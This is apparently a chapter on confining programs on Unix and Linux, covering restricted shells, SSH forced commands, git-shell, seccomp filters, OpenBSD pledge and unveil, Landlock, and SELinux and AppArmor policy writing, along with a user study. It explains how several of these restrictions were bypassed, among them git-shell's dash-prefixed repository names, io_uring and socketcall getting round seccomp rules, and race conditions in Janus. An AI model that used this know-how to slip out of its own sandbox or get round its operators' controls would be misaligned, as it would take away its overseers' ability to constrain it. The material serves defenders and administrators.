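Debian and FreeBSD both dropped rssh, and Gentoo (2020) told its users to uninstall it and look at OpenSSH's own configuration instead. Fedora's *Restricted shell for use with OpenSSH, allowing only scp and/or sftp* still lists packages for Fedora 40. Allbery had found rssh useful for years as a second line of defence on accounts he partly trusted, which is much easier than enforcing the restriction alone, as its name implied it could.

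### A few fixed requests

In the same exchange Allbery considered writing a replacement for his own backups. It would ignore whatever command the client sent and always run rsync as a server with the same standard options. OpenSSH has a general feature that works this way, the forced command. An account's key file lists the public keys that may log in to it, and the administrator can attach a command to any key. Whenever somebody logs in with that key, the server runs that command and ignores the one the client asked for. The manual's example is a key for remote backups:

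`restrict,command="dump /home"`

The holder of this key can start a backup of the home directories. She can't choose the program or its arguments, so the administrator has only one command to check.

Without `restrict`, the client can still ask the server to forward network connections, which is unrelated to the command and may be more useful to an intruder. `restrict` turns off forwarding and several other features. OpenSSH's developers also promise that it will include any restriction they add in future, so an old key file doesn't become more permissive when the server gains a new feature. Rssh had no comparable protection against new features in scp.

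A forced command can still fail if the user can change the key file, for example because the command lets her write to her home directory. It also loses most of its advantage if it is a script that acts on the client's original request, which the server provides in an environment variable. The script can compare the request with three known strings without trouble, but passing it to a shell brings back the original problem.

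Git-shell allows slightly more variety. Git stores the history of source code, and its users need to fetch changes from a server and send their own. Torvalds's *git-shell* documents the first version, in which an account could make two requests, each with a repository name as its only argument. Torvalds and Baudis's later *git-shell* manual lists four requests. Those four are still the only built-in requests in Git's current manual, although an administrator can add other commands by putting them in a special directory. By default, users get no prompt for typing commands.

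A person can review such a list. He takes the requests one at a time, reads the program behind each, and asks what the worst possible argument would make it do. Anything he hasn't thought of stays forbidden, since a request outside the list simply fails. The user also can't combine requests into something new, because git-shell has no variables, no redirection and no way to feed one command's output to another. (Developers who build tools for agents face the same choice between a shell and a few typed requests.)

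A shell with parts removed is still a programming language, so users can combine the remaining features in many ways, and the administrator has to be confident that none of them produces the forbidden result. The list of removals also has to be complete, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in any list of forbidden things. The SunOS notes mention four removals, while Bash has fifteen. Bash is a bigger shell, and several of its extra restrictions block newer options or built-in commands that would otherwise give users another way to do one of the original four things. Anyone who adds a feature to Bash has to remember to check whether restricted mode should block it.

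### Arguments to large programs

Even git-shell once failed in the same way as rssh. The two programs that handled its original requests at first accepted only a repository name. Git's developers later gave them options, which begin with a dash, but git-shell still passed along whatever name the user supplied. King (2017), in *shell: disallow repo names beginning with dash*, explained that the program therefore treated a "name" beginning with a dash as an option, and that one option displayed help text in an interactive pager. The user could then do anything a permitted pager allows. Nemec (2017), in *CVE-2017-8386 git*, noted that the fault affected only servers whose administrators had set git-shell as a login shell, which were the servers that relied on the restriction.

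The meaning of the argument had changed in another program, while git-shell's list of requests was still short and contained no mistake. King could fix the problem with one rule, that a repository name must not begin with a dash, because he knew what the argument was supposed to be and almost no real repository has such a name. Allbery had no rule like that for scp, because legitimate scp requests consist largely of options and he had to tell the harmless ones from the harmful ones.

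An administrator who adds custom commands to git-shell takes on this work. The 1984 Bell Labs report *"/bin/sh: The Biggest Unix Security Loophole"*, whose conclusion Openwall (2025) quotes, gives advice that suits such commands, though it was written for programs that run with their owner's privileges whoever starts them. Except for `su`, those programs should never start a shell, should name every other program by its full path, and should check their arguments "*very* carefully". A custom command that follows these rules can still pass a well-formed argument to a program whose next release treats it differently, so somebody has to repeat the check after upgrades.

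## What is gained and lost by filtering system calls with seccomp?

Rssh had to predict from a command line what scp or rsync would do. Checking system calls avoids the need for this prediction, because a program normally has to make a system call to affect files, the network or other processes. Dana might start `less` by typing its name, from a script, or from inside an editor. `less` makes the same system call to open a file each time, so a rule about that call applies however she started the program.

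The disadvantage is that a single system call carries little information. Restarting a web server takes a long series of calls, and nothing in any one of them shows that it is part of a restart. Seccomp filters also can't use some of the information a call does carry, for reasons that go back to an earlier generation of tools.

### How a filter decides

Seccomp's original form, from 2005, is now called strict mode. According to *seccomp* (2021) in the Linux Programmer's Manual, a process in this mode can only read from and write to files it already has open, return from a signal handler, and exit. If it makes any other system call, the kernel kills it. Most programs couldn't run in this mode, since they couldn't even request more memory.

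Filter mode, added in 2012, lets a process supply its own rules as a very small program, which the kernel runs at every system call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes the procedure:

1. The process gives up the ability to gain privileges by starting another program. (A process with administrative privileges can skip this step.)
2. It hands the filter to the kernel and can't take it back.
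3. At each system call, the kernel gives the filter a short record. It contains the call's number, the processor architecture, and up to six argument values.
4. The filter returns a verdict, and the kernel acts on it.
5. Any process that this one starts has the same filter.

| Verdict, strictest first | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
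| Trap | Skips the call and sends the program a signal |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error code that the filter chose |
| Notify | Holds the call while a supervising process decides |
| Trace | Holds the call for a process that is debugging this one |
| Log | Runs the call and records it |
| Allow | Runs the call |

If a process installs several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the strictest result. A later filter therefore cannot loosen earlier restrictions, whereas a later entry in a sudoers file can.

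The architecture matters because the meaning of a call number depends on it. A 64-bit Linux machine can usually also run 32-bit programs, which number their calls differently. A filter that checks only the number may block an operation under one number but permit it under the other. The kernel's developers call checking only the number the biggest pitfall in using seccomp.

### Blocking the network but not a file

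Suppose the administrator wants to deny network access to dana's `less`, which runs as root, and let it open only the nginx error log. The table shows roughly what a filter receives when a program on an ordinary 64-bit PC tries to open a network connection, the error log, or the file of password hashes.

| | Network connection | Error log | Password hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call number | 41 (`socket`) | 257 (`openat`) | 257 (`openat`) |
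| First argument | 2, for an internet address | -100, for the current directory | -100, for the current directory |
| Second argument | 1, for a two-way stream | A memory address | A memory address |
| Third argument | 0, for the usual protocol | 0, for reading only | 0, for reading only |

The network rule is easy to write. The filter returns an error whenever the call number is 41, so `less` can't create a socket, the endpoint a program needs for communication. The filter could also check the first argument and refuse internet sockets while allowing local ones, which connect programs on the same machine.

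A seccomp filter can't enforce the rule about files, because the second argument of `openat` is a pointer, so the filter receives the memory address of the file name and not the name itself. Comparing addresses wouldn't help, because a program can later put a different name at the same address. The filter can check whether a file is being opened for reading or writing, because the third argument is a number, but it can't check whether that file is the error log or the password hashes.

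Even the network rule has a gap if the filter allows local sockets, because `less` could use one to have another process make a network connection. The filter applies to that process only if `less` started it.

### Why filters cannot read file names

Older tools did read them. In the 1990s, web browsers opened PostScript documents in a separate viewer called ghostscript. MIT's *Lecture 7* (2025) recounts that this viewer let a document read and write other files and start processes. In 1996 researchers published Janus, a tool that confined helper programs like ghostscript by checking their system calls.

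*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes how a later version of Janus worked and what went wrong in building it. When a confined program tried to open a file, a kernel module suspended the program and notified Janus, which ran as an ordinary process. Janus fetched the details of the call, including the file name, compared them with its policy and sent back a decision. The kernel then carried out the call or returned an error.

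This arrangement allows a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, like the one that sudo's digests don't prevent. If another process or thread changes something between the check and the action, the kernel does something nobody approved.

A program could change a file name after Janus had approved it. The kernel copies numeric arguments as soon as a call begins, so the program can't alter them afterwards, but it reads a file name from the program's memory only just before using it. Another thread sharing that memory can replace the name between Janus's check and the kernel's read.

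The name can also stay the same while the file it leads to changes. A symbolic link may point to a permitted file during the check and to a forbidden one when the kernel opens it. Moving a directory can also change where a path relative to it leads. A safe copy of the name's text doesn't prevent either change.

Garfinkel considered three ways to deal with links by forbidding certain operations. Janus could stop a program from creating links to forbidden files, but unsafe links might already exist. It could stop the program from creating or renaming any links, but the program might still rename a directory that contained one. It could refuse to open any link, but a directory earlier in the path could itself be a link. He concluded that prohibitions alone probably couldn't solve the problem in general. The designers of restricted shells had the same difficulty when they listed features to remove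 from a shell.

Janus also had bugs because it kept its own record of information that the kernel already held. In one case, it recorded the type of each network socket when a program created the socket, but its programmers had overlooked a call that could change which socket a number referred to, so a program could bypass a rule about socket types. The programmers knew Unix well and several other people had read the code, yet nobody noticed the bug for several years, until a rewrite. Rssh's separate copy of scp's option rules was the same kind of mistake.

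By the time Garfinkel wrote, Janus's kernel module copied system call arguments into kernel memory before Janus checked them, and resolved file paths using the kernel's own code. This made the argument check much safer, but Janus still didn't support multithreaded programs.

Systrace, another tool of that period, also had a kernel component that passed calls to an ordinary process for a decision. Watson showed in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) that such faults in Systrace and two similar tools could let a program gain privileges or avoid the audit log.

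Seccomp's filter language has no instruction for following a pointer. A filter can check only numbers that the kernel has already copied, so nothing it checks can change before the kernel uses it. But programs pass file paths and network addresses by pointer, so a filter can't distinguish one file or address from another.

The notify verdict lets a supervising process read the program's memory, which can bring back the fault in Janus. If the supervisor reads a file name, approves it and lets the call continue, the kernel will read the name again, and it may have changed by then. The supervisor can avoid this by copying the name, opening the file itself and giving the program the open file. Garfinkel had already tried something similar, with a helper process that accessed files on the confined program's behalf.

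Refusing a call can also create a vulnerability. Some server programs start as root and then ask the kernel to lower their privileges. Garfinkel found several on FreeBSD that never checked whether the request had succeeded, so if a monitor refused the call, they kept running as root. This is a good reason for seccomp to require an ordinary user's process to set no_new_privs before installing a filter. Without that step, the user could start a program such as sudo under her own filter and make chosen calls fail while it ran as root.

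### What a default profile blocks

Most people who use seccomp filters get them by running Docker containers rather than writing their own. Docker's default profile (its set of filter rules) allows only the system calls on a list. According to Docker's documentation, this blocks "around 44" of more than 300 calls. The figure is approximate because an early version of the page, Docker (2015), already contained it by February 2016, and Linux has gained calls since.

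Docker's seccomp profile blocks system calls including those for restarting the machine, setting its clock, mounting file systems and loading code into the kernel. The kernel would refuse many of these anyway, because processes in a container usually lack the necessary privileges. The profile mainly adds a second barrier in case one of the kernel's own checks is faulty. Docker describes it as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility".

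A filter for one known program can be much tighter. *Confine* (Ghavamnia and colleagues, 2020) generated filters automatically by finding the programs that a container runs and analysing which system calls their code and libraries could make. For more than half of the 150 public Docker images tested, the filter blocked at least 145 of 326 calls, and the blocked calls cut off 51 known kernel vulnerabilities. *Temporal System Call Specialization*, published the same year by some of the same researchers, tightened the filter again after a server had started, because many servers need to start other programs only during initialisation.

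These results measure how much of the kernel a hostile program can still attack, not what the program is authorized to do. A web server must open files and send data over the network, so a filter that leaves it only fifty calls may still let an intruder copy every file the server can read. The Linux kernel documentation warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends other mechanisms, such as SELinux or AppArmor, for controlling what a program does with the calls it keeps.

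### When programs begin to use new calls

A list of permitted calls can become outdated even if the program it was written for doesn't change. Most programs make system calls through a C library, which on most Linux systems is glibc, and its developers adopt new calls as the kernel adds them. An update to the library can therefore change which calls thousands of programs make.

In 2021, glibc 2.34 began creating threads with a new system call, `clone3`, instead of `clone`. Docker's seccomp profile had no rule for `clone3`, so the kernel rejected it with the error code EPERM ("operation not permitted"). glibc fell back to `clone` only if it received ENOSYS, the code for a call that the kernel doesn't have. It treated EPERM as a final failure, so programs in affected containers could no longer start threads.

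Docker's developers couldn't simply allow `clone3`. As they explained in GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, the older `clone` passes its options as a number, which the filter can check, but `clone3` puts them in a structure in memory, which the filter can't read. Docker forbids some of those options, so the developers made the filter return ENOSYS for `clone3`. The library then falls back to `clone`, and the old rule applies.

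Florian Weimer, a glibc developer, had warned the CentOS project that browsers and container tools might need new filters. In *glibc with clone3 in the CentOS 9 buildroot*, markus reported that a Fedora 35 container on CentOS 7 was affected under both container tools he used. In Pagure's *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container*, developers traced the failure of a clock-synchronization program to the same cause. On Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, a developer suggested turning off `clone3` in Ubuntu's copy of glibc because updating the container software was harder. That change would have affected far more programs than the filters did.

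`clone3` was not the only such case. In February 2021, users reported in Arch Linux's *core/glibc 2.33 prevents Archlinux runing under systemd-nspawn* (2021) that the previous version of glibc, 2.33, had broken current Arch images under another container tool and on Docker Hub. Musl, a smaller C library, had similar problems, as did programs that used new system calls for checking or closing files.

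A seccomp filter may refuse a call because its author considered the call dangerous, or because the call didn't exist when he wrote the filter. The error code EPERM suits the first case, but ENOSYS is better for the second because the program then behaves as it would on an older kernel. Docker's filter returned EPERM for both. Developers argued over the error code in the GitHub discussion *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*, where one participant complained that making an exception for each new call was a "game of whack-a-mole".

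One participant proposed listing only the calls to block, so that new ones would work at once. Others objected that the filter should keep refusing unknown calls and that only the error code was wrong. The developers of runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, eventually settled on a rule of thumb. Linux mostly assigns call numbers in order, so if a call's number is higher than that of any call listed in the profile, runc treats the call as newer than the profile and returns ENOSYS. The rule missed `clone3`, evidently because Docker's profile listed a call with a higher number.

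Aleksa Sarai, a runc developer, agreed that he would have used ENOSYS if he had designed the system from scratch. But existing filters relied on EPERM, and some programs would have misbehaved if system calls present in every kernel suddenly appeared to be missing. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, pointed out that the choice of error code is a general problem, not specific to glibc.

These failures partly support Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying by default. The refusals led to complaints, which led to fixes. But many affected people could not change the filter, and some turned it off instead. In the discussions linked from both GitHub pages, maintainers of other projects ran their containers without seccomp or in privileged mode, which removes other protections too.

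### A new way into the kernel

Since 2019, Linux has had io_uring, an interface that lets a program place requests in memory it shares with the kernel. The kernel carries out the requests, so the program can open files or connect to the network without making the usual system call for each operation. This saves time, but it also bypasses a filter's rules about those calls, because seccomp checks only the calls that set up and operate io_uring, not the requests themselves.

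A filter that blocks only `socket` no longer keeps a program off the network if the program can use io_uring. An allowlist written before io_uring existed would block it, because io_uring's calls aren't on the list.

Io_uring has also had many vulnerabilities of its own. Google (2023) reported on a programme that pays researchers for Linux kernel exploits. Over the previous year, 60 per cent of submissions had used io_uring, and Google had paid about a million dollars for them. All the submissions that got past Google's extra protections used io_uring. Researchers look for whatever is easiest to exploit, so the 60 per cent doesn't measure io_uring's share of all kernel vulnerabilities.

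According to the announcement, Google turned io_uring off in ChromeOS and used a seccomp filter to keep Android apps from using it. Docker's default profile now blocks it too. Blocking an interface as broad as io_uring entirely is about the only useful thing a filter can do, and programs then lose the speed it offers.

### An older way in

In April 2026, researchers disclosed a kernel flaw that programs could reach through one rarely used socket family. The details became public before most Linux distributions had a fix. Docker (2026) describes how its developers tried to protect containers in the meantime.

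They first had the filter check the first argument of `socket` and refuse that family. But Linux also has an older call, `socketcall`, which handles all socket operations and takes their arguments by pointer. A filter can't read the requested family through that pointer, so Docker blocked the older call entirely in version 29.4.2.

Many 32-bit programs turned out to depend on `socketcall` for all their networking. One was SteamCMD, which downloads game servers. In *Docker 29.4.2 breaks SteamCMD in AMP containers with CreateBoundSocket error + FIX*, a user of hosting software reported getting SteamCMD to work with a custom profile that allowed `socketcall` again, along with the family of sockets that Docker had set out to block.

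In version 29.4.3, Docker allowed `socketcall` again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux. Both check when the kernel creates the socket, whichever system call the program used. On a machine with neither, programs can still create the socket through `socketcall` until the owner updates the kernel.

According to Docker's *Release notes* (2026), version 29.8.0 in September used AppArmor and SELinux to block access through `socketcall` to another socket family, which containers could use to communicate with virtual machines. Version 29.10.0, dated November, blocks a set of obsolete families. Docker had blocked such families before, then reversed the change in *Merge pull request #33108 from justincormack/revert-seccomp-sockets*.

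### Rules about groups and paths

OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix system, doesn't require programmers to list individual system calls. Instead, a program calls `pledge` to declare the only groups of operations it will use from then on. `stdio` covers basic input and output, `rpath` covers reading files, `inet` covers internet connections and `exec` covers starting programs. If the program tries to do anything outside the groups it declared, the kernel normally kills it.

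OpenBSD's developers maintain the kernel, the C library and the standard programs together. When the library starts using a new system call, they can add it to the right group in the same release, and programs keep working without changes to their promises. On Linux, separate projects maintain glibc and Docker, which is largely why the `clone3` problem spread so far.

A program uses `unveil`, OpenBSD's companion call, to specify which files and directories it will need and how it may use them. After that, the program can't see the rest of the file system. If `less` on OpenBSD unveiled only the error log, and only for reading, dana couldn't use `less` to open the password hashes.

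Programmers usually add these restrictions to the source code of their own programs. This works well for a trustworthy program that an attacker may later take over, because the programmer knows what the program needs and can make it give up the rest after it starts. It is less useful to an administrator who wants to confine somebody else's program. By default, a program started by a pledged one doesn't inherit its promises, although the pledged program can request restrictions for it.

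Landlock, which Linux has included since 2021, also works with files and directories. A process can restrict itself without administrative privileges, and the restrictions apply to every program it starts, so a small launcher can confine a program that wasn't written to use Landlock. The kernel checks the file it reaches by following the path, which avoids Janus's trouble with links. Later versions can also limit TCP connections, which carry most web and mail traffic, by port number.

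A Landlock rule set lists the kinds of access it controls, such as reading a file or deleting a directory. It denies these unless a rule allows them, and it doesn't restrict any other kind. When a new kernel can control more kinds of access, existing programs keep working, but they don't get the new protection until somebody updates the rules. Landlock's designers thus accepted some of the risk of a denylist to avoid the breakage that Docker's allowlist caused.

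A launcher could combine Landlock with seccomp. Landlock would let `less` read only the error log and the libraries and settings it needs, and a seccomp filter would stop it from creating sockets or starting other programs.

No combination of these controls can determine whether the user wanted a permitted action. Suppose a backup program is allowed to read the company's files and connect to a storage provider on the usual port for encrypted web traffic. It makes the same kinds of calls whether it is saving tonight's backup or sending the customer list to a stranger's account with the same provider. The account name is encrypted, so a rule that permits the port permits both uploads.

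## Why are SELinux and AppArmor policies hard to write?

Unlike a seccomp filter, SELinux and AppArmor can limit dana's `less` to one log file, even though it runs as root. Their policies are hard to write because the administrator has to find out which files, sockets and other programs the restricted program needs.

### Labels, domains and allow rules

SELinux attaches a label to every process and every object, such as a file, a directory or a network port. The label contains a user, a role and a type, and nearly all access decisions depend on the type. A process's type is called its domain. SELinux's main mechanism, type enforcement, checks whether a rule allows the process's domain the requested access to the object's type.

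Pearson's *Concepts* (2006), a textbook chapter on SELinux, explains this with the passwd program. Users run passwd to change their passwords, so it has to rewrite `/etc/shadow`, the file of password hashes. On ordinary Linux it runs as root to do this, and a fault in it could then expose any file on the machine. Under SELinux, the program can run in a domain called `passwd_t`, and the file can have the type `shadow_t`. A shortened version of the rule that connects them is:

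`allow passwd_t shadow_t : file { read write create };`

The rule specifies the domain that may act, the type it may act on, the class of object (here an ordinary file) and the permitted operations. The textbook's full version lists thirteen operations, including locking the file, renaming it and changing its label.

SELinux denies any access that no rule permits, and it makes no automatic exception for root. If only `passwd_t` and a few similar domains have rules for `shadow_t`, a web server can't read the password hashes even when it runs as root. Ordinary file permissions also apply, so passwd needs both root's access to the shadow file and the SELinux rule.

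### How a process gets its domain

The hashes are safe only if untrusted programs can't run in `passwd_t`. A new process normally keeps the domain of the process that started it. Dana's shell runs in `user_t`, the domain for ordinary users, so if she types `passwd`, the program would stay in `user_t` and SELinux would refuse it the file. The policy has to let the process change domain as it starts passwd, which takes three more rules:

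1. A process in `user_t` may execute a file of type `passwd_exec_t`, the type of the passwd program file.
2. A file of that type may serve as an entry point to `passwd_t`. If no other type has this permission, no other program can start in the domain.
3. A process in `user_t` may change to `passwd_t`.

Unlike a sudoers rule, a domain still applies once the program is running, and by default it also covers whatever that program starts. If passwd had a shell escape and the policy let the shell start, the shell would have no more access than passwd. That could still be a lot of access, since anyone who controls passwd can change root's password.

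Each of these rules is easy to understand, but a whole system needs a great many. According to Pearson, the challenge is to find the "many thousands of accesses" that let the system work without permitting more than necessary. Policy writers can save effort by using ready-made groups of rules. Red Hat's *Quick start to write a custom SELinux policy* describes one group that lets a domain read MySQL's configuration and another that sets up a domain transition. But policy writers still have to know that these groups exist and what each one permits.

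### AppArmor's profiles

To restrict a program with AppArmor, an administrator writes a profile that lists files by path. In a profile for nginx, the line `/srv/myweb/** r,` lets the server read everything under `/srv/myweb/`.

The server also needs its libraries, configuration, logs and network access, and the profile has to cover all of them. AppArmor provides abstractions that group some of these privileges, such as `nameservice` for looking up users and machines. Schreuders and colleagues point out that profiles can still become long and detailed, because applications depend on many layers of the system beneath them.

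| Task | SELinux | AppArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Let a server use a new directory | Give the files the right label | Add the path to the server's profile |
| Move a file into that directory | The file may keep its old label, so the server can't read it | The rule for the new path applies at once |
| Restrict one more program | Define a domain, types for its files and a transition | Write one profile |
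| Give a file a second name | The label stays the same | A different rule may apply to the new name |
| Find out which programs may read the password hashes | Search the policy for rules about the file's type | Read every profile, then add all the programs that have none |

AppArmor makes it easier for administrators to restrict a particular program, because they can refer to files by the names they already use. SELinux is better suited to protecting a particular file from every program, but administrators first have to learn a second set of names for everything on the machine.

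### A web server that cannot read its files

Suppose an administrator moves a website from `/var/www/html`, the usual place for one on Red Hat systems, to `/srv/myweb`. He changes the server's configuration and checks the ordinary file permissions, but visitors get a "403 Forbidden" error.

Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux* explains this kind of failure for the Apache web server, whose program is `httpd` and whose domain is `httpd_t`. The shipped policy lets the server read files of type `httpd_sys_content_t`, which is the type of the files in the usual directory. Files created in `/srv` inherit the type `var_t` instead, and the server has no access to that type. In simplified form, the log contains a line like this:

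`denied { getattr } comm="httpd" path="/srv/myweb/index.html" scontext=httpd_t tcontext=var_t tclass=file`

A process in `httpd_t` tried to read the size, date and other details of a file of type `var_t`, and SELinux denied the request. Servers usually do this before they read a file. An administrator can't tell from the log line alone whether the server should have access, because an intruder who had taken over the server and was searching the disk would produce similar lines.

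The best fix is usually to correct the label. The administrator runs one command to record that `/srv/myweb` and everything below it is web content, and another to apply the label to the files. The server can then read the site in its new location and gains no other access. Any other program that may read web content can now read these files too, so the directory should contain only the site.

Alternatively, the administrator can generate a rule with audit2allow, which reads denials from the log and writes rules that would have permitted the same operations. From the line above, it would produce `allow httpd_t var_t : file getattr;`. This rule isn't enough, because the server next has to open and read the file. The administrator must collect those denials too and add the missing permissions.

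The finished rule covers every file of type `var_t`, because an allow rule can't include a directory name. Many files in `/srv` and `/var` may have this type, including data unrelated to the website. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* shows the same effect with a program that checks certificates. SELinux had blocked it from writing to one directory, `cache`, but the generated rule let it write to any directory of type `var_t`. Red Hat tells readers not to use the example in production.

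He can also switch to permissive mode, either for the whole machine or just for `httpd_t`. SELinux then logs what the policy forbids but doesn't block it. Red Hat recommends this as a test, because if the server still fails, SELinux isn't the cause. If he forgets to switch back, he may not notice from the log, because its entries still contain the word "denied". He has to check another field to see that the access was allowed.

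| Response | What the server can newly read | What an intruder who controls the server gains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the label | The site in its new directory | Nothing beyond the site |
| Generate a rule and extend it until the site works | Every `var_t` file that ordinary permissions allow | Unrelated data in `/srv` and `/var` |
| Make `httpd_t` permissive | Every file that ordinary permissions allow | Freedom from all of SELinux's limits on the server |

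All three responses remove the error, so the complaints that Saltzer and Schroeder relied on to expose mistakes stop once the page loads, even if the administrator has permitted far too much.

Red Hat's tools are meant to steer administrators towards the narrower fix. One of them, sealert, explains a denial and ranks possible responses. In an example where the file had the wrong label, it gave 92.2 per cent confidence to restoring the label and 1.41 per cent to generating a rule. But it also printed the commands for generating the rule, which a hurried administrator could copy.

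If labels aren't the problem, he can look for a boolean, a ready-made switch that turns part of the policy on or off. For example, one boolean lets the web server connect to a database. Red Hat reserves audit2allow for cases where the policy lacks a rule, perhaps because a new version of a program does something new. In the same chapter, Red Hat says "Do not write your own rules" in its instructions for adding policy modules, and tells customers to use only the rules it provides.

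### Rules learned from what a program did

Administrators who generate rules from logs treat what a program did as a guide to what it needs. AppArmor has a graphical wizard that works similarly. The wizard records a program's actions while the user runs it, and the user then allows or denies each proposed rule.

Such records include actions the program didn't need. Red Hat explains that applications and libraries often request more access than their tasks require. A tool that turns every refusal into a rule would permit all of these requests, along with anything the program tried to do because of a bug or an attack. The *audit2allow* manual (Srivastava and Walsh, 2010) warns administrators against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" it recommends. It says that defining a new domain or type is often better because this can permit the required operations more narrowly, but the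 administrator has to design it.

The records also omit legitimate actions that didn't happen while the tool was recording. A randomly chosen week of logs has less than a one-in-four chance of including a job that runs once a month. The logs can also miss error handling, yearly certificate renewals and features that nobody has tried yet. These actions fail after the administrator enforces the policy, perhaps months after he last thought about it.

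The policy writer could record for longer, but programs usually run unrestricted during recording, and a malicious one could damage the system before it has a policy. If he records in enforcing mode instead, the program may stop when it tries something the incomplete policy doesn't allow. He then has to add a rule, restart the program and wait for the next refusal, possibly many times.

SELinux's log may also be incomplete. To avoid filling it with harmless attempts, policy writers use `dontaudit` rules, which suppress the log entry but still deny the access. If one of these hidden denials is the reason a program fails, the administrator has to turn the logging back on and search through many unrelated messages. (A person who tells an agent's command gate to remember an approval is also making a rule from one past action.)

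### What happened when people tried it

Schreuders, McGill and Payne tested how well people could write policies with SELinux, AppArmor and their own system, FBAC-LSM. They recruited 46 people, mainly IT students and members of a Linux user group and a security association. Seven left early, so the analysis covers 39. On average, participants rated their Linux knowledge at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, but some managed Linux systems or provided security services professionally.

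Every participant used all three systems, in random order. This within-subjects design prevents differences between people from explaining differences between systems. Before using each system, participants watched a video about how it worked and another of someone using it to restrict a sample program. They had about an hour per system and could ask for help. Nobody told them that one of the researchers had created FBAC-LSM.

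Participants had to restrict two programs. One was the Opera web browser, which still had to be able to visit websites, download files and connect to a chat service. The other was KSirtet, a Tetris-like game that participants were told came from an untrusted website. The researchers had turned it into a simulated Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a harmless one. It tried to read password hashes and private browser data, change system files and connect to the network. Ordinary file permissions would have stopped some of this, so the researchers loosened them to see what each security system would block.

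Afterwards the researchers checked whether the browser and the game still worked. They then replaced each with a test program that tried to use sensitive resources, 23 in the browser's case and 29 in the game's.

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean usability score, out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Mean time spent, in minutes | 45 | 29 | 40 |
| Enforced a policy for the browser | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
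| Browser ran under the enforced policy | 3 of 7 (43%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |
| Policy both enforced and working, as a share of all | 3 of 31 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 34 of 39 (87%) |
| Chat also worked, as a share of all | 1 of 31 (3%) | 8 of 38 (21%) | 19 of 39 (49%) |
| Mean number of sensitive resources still exposed | 43.0 | 30.3 | 14.3 |

The usability scores come from a standard ten-question survey that 37 participants completed for all three systems. The researchers used guidelines that rate a score below 50 as unacceptable and one above 70 as at least passable. They also cite a 2006 study of Polaris, a system for restricting Windows programs, in which ten participants gave an average score of 44.2.

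With SELinux, 21 of the 31 participants had no browser policy. Several said they were uncomfortable with the command line and had done only what they could with the graphical tools. With AppArmor, most of the failures to enforce a policy occurred because participants had left the profile in complain mode, in which AppArmor only logs violations. Ten participants had written a browser profile but left it in this mode. Closing the wizard could cause this, probably without the user noticing. If all ten profiles had been enforced, AppArmor's rate would have been 92 per cent, slightly above FBAC-LSM's.

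Of the 25 AppArmor profiles that were enforced, 11 stopped the browser from running, so enforcement alone wouldn't have been enough. Schreuders and colleagues expect people to turn off a security mechanism that breaks their programs, so a very strict profile may give no protection.

The exposure figures count resources from both programs, including those left without an enforced policy. The researchers don't state how many participants this comparison covers. Adding up their averages for all the machines they could test gives about 46, 29 and 19, which leaves the order unchanged.

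### The browser and the Trojan

Among the 23 participants who enforced a browser policy with both systems, AppArmor left an average of 4.7 resources exposed, compared with 7.8 for FBAC-LSM. For the game, AppArmor left more resources exposed than FBAC-LSM, with averages of 14.5 and 6.0.

None of the 25 enforced AppArmor profiles for the browser allowed it to read the hashes in the password file, but at least 17 of the 27 enforced profiles for the game did. These counts come from subtracting the machines without enforced profiles from the researchers' totals. The researchers compare 74 per cent for AppArmor with 6 per cent for FBAC-LSM, but only the AppArmor figure includes machines without an enforced profile. Among enforced policies, the figures are about 63 per cent for AppArmor and 6 per cent for FBAC-LSM.

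Opera had no reason to open the password file, so the proposed rules were unlikely to include it. The game tried to open the file, and most participants who enforced a profile allowed this. The researchers saw some people click "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains why AppArmor took the least time. Those who noticed nothing suspicious included doctoral students, security professionals and Linux administrators.

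Learned policies may therefore work reasonably well for a trustworthy program that an attacker might later take over. They work badly for a program that is already malicious, because it can add harmful requests to the list, and the user has to recognise which requests a game, for example, shouldn't make.

### Describing a program by its function

In FBAC-LSM, the user describes what a program is for by choosing functions such as "Web Browser" or "Game" from a list. Each function includes the detailed permissions it normally needs, and the user fills in particulars such as the download folder. The wizard suggests functions and many of the particulars by analysing the program's files without running the program, so the Trojan could not add its behaviour to its own policy. Users also had an easier decision, since most people know whether they downloaded a game, but few know which system files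 a game should open.

The approach caused other mistakes. The researchers' "Web Browser" function wrongly gave access to private Firefox data, so Opera could read a Firefox file on 38 of the 39 machines. Sharing the function spread the error to nearly every participant's policy, but it also meant that one correction would fix them all. The wizard didn't suggest the chat function for Opera, so participants had to add it themselves. For KSirtet, a game that didn't need the network, it suggested "Network Game" as well as "Game", and half of the enforced policies allowed outgoing connections. It also failed to predict a score file that didn't exist yet, so under 22 of the 32 enforced policies the game ran but couldn't save high scores.

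The study can't show how much of FBAC-LSM's advantage came from describing programs by function. FBAC-LSM also enforced policies by default and guided users through the whole process in one wizard. Its creators had chosen the programs, designed the tests and written the functions in advance, so participants could use expert knowledge that they had to supply themselves when using the other systems. But FBAC-LSM was new software that sometimes crashed, which may have lowered its score.

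The SELinux results are the least complete. Seven machines froze at start-up, apparently because of rules that participants had written, and the researchers excluded those machines. Counting them as failures would reduce the share of SELinux browser policies that were enforced and working from 10 to 8 per cent. For the game, a conflict with existing SELinux rules prevented 22 participants from creating a policy, leaving nine usable results. Two of these had an enforced policy, and both policies let the game read the password hashes.

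The software dates from about 2009, so the scores don't measure today's tools. In a follow-up, *Towards usable application-oriented access controls*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne used qualitative analysis to identify what made the three systems easier or harder to use, and proposed changes to each.

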